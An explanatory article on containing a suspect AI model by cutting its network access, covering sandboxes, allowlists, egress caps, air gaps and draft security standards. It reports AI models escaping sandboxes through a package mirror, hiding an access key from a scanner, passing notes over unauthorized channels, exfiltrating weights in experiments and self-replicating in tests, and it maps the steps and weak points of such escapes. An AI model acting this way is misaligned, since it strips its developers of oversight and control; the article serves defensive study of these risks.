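# Cutting Internet and Network Access for a Suspect AI Model

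## What a network connection gives an AI model

A developer that no longer trusts an AI model can contain it without shutting it down by cutting its network access. The developer removes some or all of the model's links to the public internet, the company's internal systems and other running copies of the model. Staff can still study the model or give it work that needs no connection. Cutting access is meant to stop self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control, and outside coordination, in which a model exchanges messages without permission with people, services or other AI systems beyond its task.

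Governments and companies have long isolated sensitive computers from intruders. Isolating a computer because of the AI model running on it is a newer idea, and one such attempt failed publicly in July 2026. Models under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report.

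### From the weights to the network

A trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the weights as the main thing to protect, because anyone who obtains a copy can run the model without the company's safeguards. To run a model, the developer loads its weights onto specialised chips on a server in a data centre. Many copies can run at once, and each copy working on its own task is called an instance.

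*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from the system that contains it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that includes a model and a content filter. For network access, the most important part of the system is the harness, the software that passes text to the model and acts on the text the model returns.

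*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's words, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the server that runs the model. The server converts the prompt into tokens (whole numbers that stand for pieces of text), the model produces new tokens, and the server turns those back into text. That text is either an answer for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the server. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user.

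An AI model has no network connection of its own. If it writes a request for a web page, nothing happens until another program fetches the page. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states for software developers that the model "never runs anything on its own". It also states that tools let a model take actions with side effects, such as sending an email or changing a record, and get information from outside its training data, such as today's prices. Summarising and translating need no tool. A connection therefore gives a model fresh information and a way to act at a distance, but most of its skill is in its weights and remains when the connection is cut.

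The machines around the model do have connections, however. The server that holds the weights must receive requests, and the code that the model writes must run somewhere. Developers usually run that code in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that such code can use whatever files, credentials (passwords and access keys) and network its environment offers. Anthropic changed one of its designs for this reason. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first version that kept the harness, the credentials and the model's code in one container, and a later version that moved the harness and the credentials out so that code in the sandbox could no longer reach the credentials.

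A network connection can let a model reach internal services outside its sandbox and, beyond those, the internet. In the research environment that OpenAI used before the July incident, each run got its own container with a command line, a browser and a package installer, and engineers set the network boundary separately from the container. Runs got software from a package mirror, an internal server holding copies of public software. Some could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. A sandbox with no direct internet access could therefore still connect to machines that had it.

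### A coding agent and its connections

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to move an old program to a newer version of a public software library. The agent has to install the library, read its documentation and tell the engineer what it changed.

| Step | Connection | What is left after a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the request and working on it | Harness to the server that holds the weights | Nothing: the model does no work without this link |
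| Installing the library | Sandbox to a package mirror or a public software site | Software that someone installed beforehand |
| Reading the documentation | Sandbox to a website, or a search tool on the developer's servers to the web | What the weights retain, and any stored copies of the pages |
| Reporting to the engineer | Model's text, through the harness, to a screen; sometimes also a tool that posts to a chat service | The text on the screen |

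Installation is the easiest of these to do without a live connection. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex first runs setup scripts with full internet access to fetch what the job needs, then starts the agent with internet access off by default. OpenAI applies the same default to commands when Codex runs on a user's own computer. Documentation is harder to fetch in advance, since the agent may not know which page it needs until it is halfway through the work.

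The model's final report is the hardest connection to remove. The report is just text, so the model needs no tool to send it. A developer who wants any use out of the model has to let someone read what it writes, and that person can share it anywhere.

### Places to cut

A developer can cut at the tool, at the sandbox, on the internal network or at the edge of the data centre.

Removing a tool is quick and precise, but if the engineer's agent loses its search tool, it may still fetch the same documentation with an ordinary command from the sandbox. Blocking the sandbox's network access, in turn, can leave tools that run outside it connected. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the tool that runs commands, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits. Web search for Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, outside any sandbox on the customer's side. To cut off access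 to the documentation completely, a developer has to both remove the search tool and block the sandbox's network access.

Neither step is necessarily hidden from the model. Codex puts a description of the sandbox, including its network access, in the prompt and adds a new one if the settings change mid-conversation. A developer who doesn't want to tell the model about the cut has to change these messages, and even then the model will see its requests fail.

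Cutting internal network access separates the sandbox from package mirrors, credential stores and other instances. The July incident showed why this layer matters, because the agents got out through a package mirror. OpenAI now runs high-risk work behind two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines, so that a fault in one should not open the other.

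The outermost place to cut the connection is the data centre's edge, where a cut affects every machine inside, including those doing unrelated work. The most developed plan for a cut there is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the best-equipped state attackers. The design keeps the weights in inner enclaves that run only approved code, inside a larger network with no external connections. Experiments carried out by AI models run in the larger network, away from the weights. The draft classifies models that try to copy themselves out as a kind of insider threat but does not yet include measures specifically for them. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues expect defences against foreign intelligence services to provide much of the protection needed against such models. That is plausible for theft of the weights,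 but less obviously true for a model passing short messages.

### Air gap, allowlist and egress cap

An air gap is the absence of any network link between a system and the outside. The glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems (2015), a US government body, specifies that the two sides have no physical connection and that data crosses only by hand, under human control. People can still carry data across in either direction, or repeat what they have read. An air gap also doesn't separate the machines inside it from one another, and the inside can be large. The network that Thiergart and colleagues propose may join several distant sites by encrypted links and still count as air-gapped. Under an air gap, the coding agent gets its library from a disk that somebody has brought in.

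An allowlist names the only destinations a system may contact. A common way to enforce one is to force all traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this arrangement for the company's coding agent. Anthropic warns that its filter restricts domains but does not otherwise inspect the traffic between the agent and a permitted destination. OpenAI's ready-made list for software work in Codex, its coding agent, has about 70 domains and includes GitHub, a site where programmers publish code as well as download it. Codex users can narrow this access by allowing only the types of request meant for reading.

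An egress cap limits how much data may leave a protected computer or data centre in a given time, whatever the data is. Model weights are so large that a low enough cap makes copying them slow, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic announced a preliminary version in May 2025 and hoped to lower the limits over time. A cap does not stop small transfers, such as a message, a password or a short program, and it does not limit incoming data. It would hardly affect the coding agent, which downloads the library and sends out a report of only a page of text.

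### When a model is suspect

A model is suspect when its developer has evidence, for example from tests, but not proof, that it pursues aims the developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, following the instructions for entrants to the public benchmark it was working on. This looks more like excessive zeal than hostility, but a developer watching it could not be sure.

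Logs of unexplained actions are another source, and people can easily misread them. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged a sweep of the research network, a systematic check of which services would respond. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing that OpenAI's models were behind it. OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement only on 20 July, while investigating an alert from the previous day about unusual calls to its identity systems.

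Researchers can also study the patterns of numerical activity inside the model as it answers. A pattern that usually goes with deception would be grounds for suspicion even if the answers looked harmless. This work requires direct access to the weights, so in Thiergart and colleagues' design it takes place inside the enclaves. The written reasoning that many models produce before they act is easier to read. One model in OpenAI's account disguised an access key to get it past a security scanner and stated that purpose in its reasoning.

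Cutting network access is one of several possible responses to a suspect model. It limits what the model can reach while it runs. Pausing the model stops all its instances but keeps the weights in storage. Slowing it means running fewer instances, allowing fewer actions per hour or requiring human approval before each action, while leaving its connections in place. Deletion destroys the weights and is irreversible once the last copy is gone.

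A developer may use several of these measures within days. On 20 July OpenAI began blocking all outbound network access for work in the affected research environment. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the family of models involved and locked down their weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It moved the weights to restricted storage and did not announce their deletion. SecurityWeek reported that in August the company paused part of its training for two weeks and separately rebuilt its network boundaries.

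### Four settings

During training, the model attempts many tasks, often with tools, and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results. A connection left open at this stage can therefore shape the model itself. When OpenAI reviewed a training run behind the model that drove the July incident, it found that probing the surrounding infrastructure had sometimes earned a reward and had become more frequent as training went on. Cutting connections can also hamper training, which moves a great deal of data between machines. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their limits may make it infeasible to split a training run across several sites.

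Evaluations need a strong boundary because developers often turn off other safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such a test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and harness. A model under evaluation may therefore be more dangerous than the released version, but also easier to isolate because no customers are using it.

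For a model used inside the company, the internal network matters at least as much as the internet. An employee's agent may work with private code, chat channels and shared computing clusters. Even after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, a replay of earlier jobs showed a model exploring other machines under its user's account and trying and failing to enter those of colleagues. Cutting off only this agent's web access would have left it connected to the internal network.

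The developer has the least control over a model's network access when the model serves the public. Customers reach the model over the internet, so a full air gap ends the service. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use on its platform involves tools that customers define and run themselves. If the coding agent belongs to a customer, the developer can turn off its own web search, but the sandbox, the package downloads and the chat service stay connected on the customer's side. The developer can then either ask the customer to disconnect them or stop answering the agent's requests.

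## Self-exfiltration and outside coordination

A model self-exfiltrates when it copies its weights to computers its developer does not control, or gets someone else to copy them there. Control here means the practical power to stop the model, and legal ownership is not enough. In outside coordination, "outside" means outside the model's task, so two instances in the same building can do it by exchanging messages that go beyond their tasks and that nobody has permitted. A model can do either without the other, and the amounts of data involved differ so much that a safeguard that slows one may have no effect on the other.

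### Where the idea came from

Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, described the danger early on in *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023). Leike's rule of thumb was that a developer controls a model if it runs on the developer's servers. Once it runs elsewhere, the developer can only ask the owners of those machines to stop it, and they may not respond. Leike thought an exfiltration would probably be irreversible, because copies are easy to make and hard to find. The cause could be misalignment, where the model does not stay as its developer intends, or misuse, where somebody instructs it to leave.

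Leike was more reserved about what would happen next. An escaped model would probably fall behind newer ones, since training a better model takes a great many chips and world-class skill. It might run a business, possibly a criminal one, to pay its cloud bills. Leike also pointed out that the better the security, the more capable any model that does escape will be.

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a related scenario called "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as one in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The paper also traces how developers changed their own rules over a period when test scores rose. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it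 from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases.

Self-replication and self-exfiltration overlap but are not the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica, with weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. A copy on another of the developer's own clusters would meet that definition but would not be self-exfiltration. If a model copies its weights to an outsider's disk and nothing runs them, it has exfiltrated itself without replicating, and the developer has already lost control of the weights.

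### Five steps

To exfiltrate itself and keep operating, a model has to gain access to its weights, move them out, obtain outside computing power, start running there and stay running. The order can vary. For example, a model may secure an outside machine first so that it has somewhere to send the weights.

| Step | Network link needed | Data crossing the developer's border |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | Internal link from the sandbox to the machines that hold them | None |
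| Move them out | Outgoing link, unless a person carries a disk | The whole file, from tens of gigabytes to a terabyte or more |
| Obtain computing power | Outgoing link to a cloud company, or to a machine the model breaks into | Kilobytes of forms, payments or commands |
| Run there | Outgoing link until the new copy works | Kilobytes of commands, if the outside machine downloads its own software |
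| Stay running | None to the developer | None |

An egress cap only hinders the step that moves a lot of data, which is copying the weights out. An air gap blocks that step and also keeps the model from buying or seizing outside machines. Separating the sandbox from the machines that hold the weights stops the attempt at the first step, even if the outer network boundary has a flaw. Once a copy is running on outside machines, the developer has no connection left to cut that would stop it.

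Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing a model's weights into a smaller file makes them easier to sneak out of a data centre.

### What replication tests have found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025 to test these steps one at a time. Its tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, allowed ten tries, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of those groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models were good at getting money and computing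 power and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

AISI considered models unlikely to succeed at this in the real world, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence and undetected. The 60% figure warrants some caution because a model with an independent 60% chance at each of five steps would get through all five about 8% of the time.

Air and colleagues at the safety group Palisade Research tested the steps together in May 2026. Each of their main runs used two containers on a closed network. One held the agent and a set of weights, and the other ran a web application with a deliberate flaw. The researchers used a single prompt to instruct the agent to break into the second container and install a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives results for seven of the ten models they tested.

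| Model | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |

The Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen, a model that anyone can download. Their scores therefore measure skill at installing a model somewhere else, not self-exfiltration. But the Claude models did get better at this. Opus 4, from May 2025, found the weights in 35 of 36 runs but copied them in only 8. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied them in all 35 runs in which it found them, and 29 of those copies worked. The late steps at which AISI saw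 models struggle in 2025 had become much less of an obstacle, at least in an easy setting, and developers have released stronger models since.

In another trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. It broke into each through a different flaw and had no human help after the first prompt.

Every target in these tests had one simple flaw and easily accessible login details, and lacked the defences of a real company. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such environments to soft jelly, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues acknowledge that the targets were weak, and add that finding weakly defended machines with suitable chips would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. For a developer considering a network cut, it matters more that the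 weights were on the machine where the agent was working and that the path to the target was open. A suspect model at a large company would more often work in a sandbox on one machine while its weights were on another.

In a minority of runs, the agent noticed that the weights were publicly available and, without anyone suggesting it, had the target download them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. For an open model, the one step that moves a lot of data can therefore bypass the developer's network, and an egress cap would not slow it. This route is not available for a closed model, whose weights have no public source.

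Later papers examine how little hardware a copy needs. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) describes an experiment that released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, into an isolated virtual network. The worm used a language model small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Individual break-ins often failed, but the surviving copies kept trying until one worked. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested cheap household devices for Anthropic. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

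The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes Zhou and Freeman's replication test, in which the open model GLM-5.2 reached all 8 machines of a small network in 4 of 5 trials. The machines had an open port that required no login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed neither hacking nor self-replication. His objection is fair for this part of the work, which mainly shows that a capable model can put a small one on unfamiliar machines. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

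*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It bases this rating on two studies from 2025, one of them RepliBench, so it does not cover the end-to-end tests of 2026. Its main reservation, which also applies to the 2026 tests, is that no model had to get resources, avoid detection and keep running while people tried to stop it.

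AISI had seen no spontaneous self-exfiltration attempts by the end of 2025, but researchers can provoke them. In an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents which indicated that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the comparison group. The absence of spontaneous attempts should give a developer with a suspect model little reassurance, because that record comes mostly from models nobody had reason to suspect.

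### Whom a model might contact

Outside coordination needs far less skill than self-exfiltration, and what it requires depends on who receives the message.

A human helper could rent a server for the model, carry a disk out of the building or argue its case in public. The model needs an outgoing link to reach a stranger, but it can reach staff without one because they already read what it writes. To contact another company's AI system, it needs either an outgoing link or a customer who runs both systems and passes text between them. Instances of the same model can communicate through any place inside the company where one can write and another can read. A message to a later version of the model has to last until that version is trained or started, and the sender can't count on a reply.

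All of these messages are tiny. Ten kilobytes hold about 1,600 words of English, enough for a plan, a password or a plea for help. The Qwen weights in Air and colleagues' test came to about 119 gigabytes, roughly 12 million times as much. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use a one-terabyte model as their example and note that companies serving models often allow hundreds of gigabytes of traffic in and out each day. Staff watching traffic volume might notice an extra terabyte but would not notice a ten-kilobyte message.

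An egress cap hinders only the removal of the weights, while an allowlist or an air gap can also stop a short message. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sent a message to the outside when it got out of its sandbox. Air and colleagues note that the episode involved no transfer of weights.

### Theft, direct harm and rogue deployment

Human attackers can steal a model's weights without its help. Defences against them also hinder a model that tries to copy itself out, because in both cases the weights have to leave the same network. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over a server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. Their defence recomputes what the model should have written and flags answers that deviate. As they acknowledge, it would not catch a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour, because the recomputed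 answer would contain the same text. Theft and self-exfiltration overlap in Leike's misuse case, where a spy instructs the model to copy itself out. This still counts as self-exfiltration because the model does the copying.

A model can also do harm online without moving its weights. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a Claude model reaching the internet during tests and getting into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later counted four incidents after searching about 481 million transcripts. A break-in becomes outside coordination if the model uses the machine it has entered to pass messages. Cutting the outgoing link stops the harm either way, because the model has to keep sending commands.

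Another danger is a model running outside its developer's safeguards, which can happen on the developer's own machines. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the term "rogue deployment" for this. In an interview recorded in May 2026, the podcast host Robert Wiblin described a METR project in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a hostile Claude might start a rogue deployment. Cutting the network at the edge of the data centre would keep the unsupervised copy from reaching anything outside, but it would not prevent the rogue deployment itself.

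### Four hard cases

If a model directs outside computers while its weights stay in the data centre, as the controlling model did in Zhou and Freeman's test, it is causing direct harm rather than self-exfiltrating. If those computers run other AI systems, it is coordination. A network cut stops the model's commands at once but doesn't undo what they have already started. The copies of Qwen in Air and colleagues' test needed nothing further from the machine that had installed them. A closed model could likewise send out only a few kilobytes to leave a weaker model running outside with instructions to follow. The cut works fully only if it comes before the model has done this.

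A model that persuades an employee to copy it has self-exfiltrated under the definition, even though a person made the copy. The persuasion may happen in a conversation the employee was supposed to have, so there is no forbidden connection to remove. Cutting network access would stop the employee from uploading the weights over the company's network, but not from carrying them out on a disk. A rule that no single person can copy the weights helps here, and Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the models they protect. The older argument about keeping an AI in a box includes the question of whether a capable model could persuade both people.

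Instances of a model can leave notes for each other on an internal server without moving any weights or using the internet. This counts as coordination if the notes go beyond the instances' tasks and nobody has allowed it, so sharing files for a joint job doesn't count. In July 2026, instances at OpenAI used this kind of message board, which OpenAI classes among "unauthorized channels". An air gap around the whole data centre doesn't stop such notes. To stop them, the developer has to give each instance its own storage and close every shared service that the instances can write to, which also prevents agents that work as a team from doing their work.

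The slowest case is a model publishing text so that later models will train on it. The text may be only a few kilobytes long and needs no reply, but it still counts as outside coordination, with a later version as the recipient. Cutting the network stops the model from posting the text directly, if it hasn't already. It doesn't stop users from publishing articles or code they take from the model's answers. A developer that trains new models on transcripts of old ones also opens a route that doesn't need internet access.

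It is better to intervene where data enters training. Thiergart and colleagues propose isolating all outside data until it passes automated checks and human review. They are concerned with sabotage by foreign states, but the same checks would apply to text from a suspect model. They concede that reliably detecting such material is an unsolved research problem. A developer can exclude the suspect model's transcripts with more certainty, because it knows which ones they are.

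## Air gaps

The Committee on National Security Systems took its definition of an air gap from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for internet engineers. The glossary illustrates the definition with two computers on opposite sides of a room and a person who carries a disk between them to move data. The air gap remains intact no matter how much data the computers exchange this way.

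Shirey's definition rules out physical connections but doesn't mention wireless ones. Other definitions, such as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, exclude both. In 2022 the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the certificates websites use to prove their identity, discussed adding "or wirelessly" to its own definition. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, wanted a stricter definition, under which nobody could overcome the separation without physical tampering that leaves evidence, such as a cable where there should be none. Josefowitz worried that people would otherwise think they could meet the wireless condition in software. That would be a poor safeguard against a suspect model, since software may be able to switch the wireless chip back on.

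In a second official usage, an air gap is the point where a person reviews a system's output. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *logical perimeter* as a boundary around all the intended users who receive its output without a reliable human review, and notes that the place where that review happens is commonly called an "air gap". By this definition, researchers who read a suspect model's answers straight from the screen are on the model's side of the gap, however physically secure the data centre is.

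### Weaker arrangements with the same name

Companies also use the term "air gap" for systems that are still connected by cable. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and rates logical and cloud air gaps as easier to keep up to date but less secure than physical ones. In a logical air gap, the equipment stays connected and software settings keep the two sides apart.

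Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with an air gap. A firewall sits on a working connection and blocks some of the traffic. A private cloud is a group of servers reserved for one customer, who normally reaches them over a network. A sandbox with one permitted link blocks all traffic except to a single destination, such as an internal package mirror. OpenAI's models found a way out through such a mirror in July 2026. All three arrangements fail Josefowitz's test, because a software flaw or a wrong setting can open them without anyone touching the hardware.

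Firewalls are faster to put in place than air gaps. A developer can tighten a firewall within minutes of becoming suspicious. It could also disconnect a data centre's cables in an afternoon, but that would cut off staff elsewhere as well as the model. An air gap that people can work behind takes much longer to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues limit the first version of their SL5 draft to measures that take years to plan, such as buildings and chips. They want AI companies to be able to reach full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to.

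### One-way links and carried disks

Some isolated networks have a link through a data diode, which NIST's *Data Diode* defines as a device that "allows data to travel only in one direction". A typical design uses an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so software cannot open a return path. Strictly speaking, a network with a diode no longer has an air gap, because the diode is a physical connection that moves data without a person carrying it.

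A diode that points inward can deliver documents and software while letting nothing out, and one that points outward can deliver logs while letting no commands in. In its report on protecting model weights from theft, the US research organisation RAND (2024) suggests using outward diodes to send monitoring logs to a separate network with no other connections, where nobody who takes over the original network can edit them. A suspect model on the original network could still add entries to its logs, but it could not erase any.

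An inward diode slows a coding agent's work. A package installer normally sends out a request for a library and waits for the reply. The diode blocks that request, so somebody outside has to guess which packages the agent will need and send them in. A developer could add an outward diode to carry the requests. The two diodes together would restore a two-way connection, but there would be a fixed place to inspect the traffic in each direction.

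Without a diode, data crosses on disks, and the checks differ by direction. Thiergart and colleagues would hold incoming data in an area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated checks cover everything a model might read, including prompts, code, configuration files, images and sound. Anything they flag is quarantined until a decision is made, and people review all of it or a sample. The developer also records which version of the screening tool checked each item, so it can recheck old data when the tools improve.

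RAND recommends that several people review and approve every removal of data, and expects removals to be rare. It would limit each disk to a hundredth of the size of the weights (10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model) and total outgoing data to 50 gigabytes a month. At that rate, removing a one-terabyte model would take 20 months. But 50 gigabytes can hold about 8 billion words of English, so only the reviewers can stop a message from getting out.

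### From RAND's levels to the SL5 enclave

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five security levels by the strength of the attacker each should stop. Level 4 is meant to stop most ordinary operations by leading state hackers. It still allows network connections to the machines that hold the weights, but only through simple, specialised hardware that can pass requests to the model and cannot run other programs.

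Level 5 is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. RAND expected that training, and research that needs direct access to the weights, would move to a completely isolated network, where people would do nearly all their work on site. A model serving customers cannot be isolated this way, so RAND proposed a sealed device that would hold the weights and answer requests but be physically unable to output the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and judged level 5 as a whole unachievable at the time. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the measures of level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

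Thiergart and colleagues take the name SL5 from RAND's top level, but their draft puts much more behind the air gap. RAND was concerned only with the theft of weights. The draft also protects research code and the model's inputs and outputs, so the isolated network covers all development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models. Within that network, the enclaves that hold the weights are isolated again. The draft is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which may earn more by using a model for research than by serving customers. No part of the network is open to the public, which avoids the problem RAND's sealed device was meant to solve. A company that wants to sell access to the same model still has to solve that problem.

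Requests and new code can enter an enclave, and answers can leave. All code must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters, and nobody may write and run programs interactively inside. Enclaves have no direct network links to one another. A hardware limit on outgoing data is meant to keep the weights from leaving with the answers. To keep answers small, the draft suggests removing the model's written reasoning, combining many results into one, or sending out only a general plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside carries out.

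These reductions suit a trusted model better than a suspect one. A suspect model's written reasoning is some of the best evidence a developer has about it, so a monitor would have to read the reasoning inside the enclave before it is removed. If the suspect model writes a general plan for another model to follow, it is instructing a second AI system with the developer's permission, and that system could carry out a harmful step that the suspect model could not carry out itself.

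The draft includes other hardware requirements. The AI chips must control which parts of their memory the server can read, and the server must be unable to override them even with full administrator rights. The chips must also refuse to run unsigned code, encrypt the data they exchange with one another and resist physical tampering. These protections would help if a model took over the server it runs on, because control of the server would not be enough to read the weights from the chips.

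Chips on the market do not yet do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that suppliers' security promises exclude physical attacks. Current chips also have no defence against someone combining individually approved operations to get data out.

The rooms follow rules for government facilities that handle secret intelligence. The rooms have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Two authorised people must be present at all times. RAND goes as far as physically removing speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the computers, which would meet Josefowitz's standard.

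RAND's design would let the complete weights leave the isolated network only inside its sealed device. The later design by Thiergart and colleagues is more permissive, letting encrypted disks carry whatever is too large for an enclave's outgoing link, which could include a full copy of the weights bound for another enclave. Moving a model between sites would be hard otherwise, but the model's safety in transit depends on the encryption and the people carrying the disks.

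### What still has to cross

The table lists what has to pass between an isolated model and the rest of the company if the model is to be useful.

| What crosses | Direction | Usual route | What it offers a suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and documents | In | A terminal inside the gap, a screened disk or an inward diode | News of the outside, and possibly a reply to an earlier message |
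| Answers | Out | A person who reads, copies or carries them | A message, or code that somebody later runs on a connected machine |
| Software updates | In | A screened disk or an inward diode | New tools, and any instructions an outsider has hidden in them |
| Monitoring data | Out | An outward diode, or staff who read it inside | Text addressed to whoever reads the logs |
| Maintenance staff | Both | A guarded door | People who remember what they have read |

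The model's answers matter most, since they are the reason for keeping it running. Even if the only way out is a person who reads each answer and repeats it outside, information can still leave, though slowly. At 250 words a minute, that person would read ten kilobytes of text in under seven minutes, while a terabyte would take about 1,200 years without a break.

Some valuable technical knowledge is just as small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A suspect model that does AI research behind an air gap will produce this kind of knowledge, and its developer will want to use it outside.

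Unlike a network cable, a human reviewer can refuse to pass on what the model produces. An attentive reviewer would probably stop a plain request to contact a stranger, unless the model persuaded them to allow it. A long program is harder to judge because the reviewer may not understand every line, and it can act on the internet once somebody runs it on a connected computer. The developer can keep such code inside the air gap, but then it loses much of its usefulness.

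When an important service inside an air gap fails, the quickest repair may be to plug in a connected laptop, which would breach the gap. RAND warns that attackers can cause a failure to prompt this kind of repair, and its level 5 forbids outside devices even while a critical system is down. A developer with a suspect model inside has another reason to follow this rule, because the model may have helped cause the failure.

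### What has crossed real air gaps

The best-known case of malware crossing an air gap is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges and became public in 2010. It came in on a USB drive, according to ABC-CLIO's *Air Gapping*. The worm carried its own instructions, so it could do its damage without an outside connection.

Stuxnet was far from the only such attack. RAND cites the security company ESET's count of 17 malware families that used USB devices to get into isolated networks over 15 years, all probably the work of states. Almost half let the attackers send commands in and receive answers, with people unknowingly carrying the messages on USB drives. Many ran for years before anyone noticed, and others may well remain undiscovered.

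Gaps also fail by accident. Many classified US networks run automated tests that check whether anything inside can reach the internet. One of RAND's experts put the number of unintended communications on such networks at about 300 a year. This is one person's figure and doesn't include the number of networks, so it is weak evidence of how often any single gap fails. But it suggests that even organisations with long practice at isolation have to keep looking for unintended connections. Researchers have also shown that isolated machines can leak small amounts of data through physical side effects of their operation. Many consider these leaks too slow for a full set of weights, but they could reveal an encryption key.

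This history is mostly about outsiders trying to get in, but a suspect model is already inside. RAND considers communicating across a gap easier once hostile software is running behind it, so the model would already be past the hardest step. But the state attackers had people outside who built the software and collected what it sent, while a model without a helper could put a message on a disk and have nobody to receive it.

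The accidental failures are more worrying for a developer, because a model that runs day and night could find an open connection before the staff do. At level 4, RAND calls for test software next to the weights. The software constantly tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet, as a developer fears the model might, and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Thiergart and colleagues also require regular tests of whether data can get out.

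### Models at work without an internet link

Governments already use large models on isolated networks. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed a model based on GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models on servers that customers can run in their own buildings with no link to Google or the internet. Analysts can use such models to summarise, translate and search documents they already hold. Customers are willing to pay for this, which is good evidence that a model can do valuable work behind an air gap.

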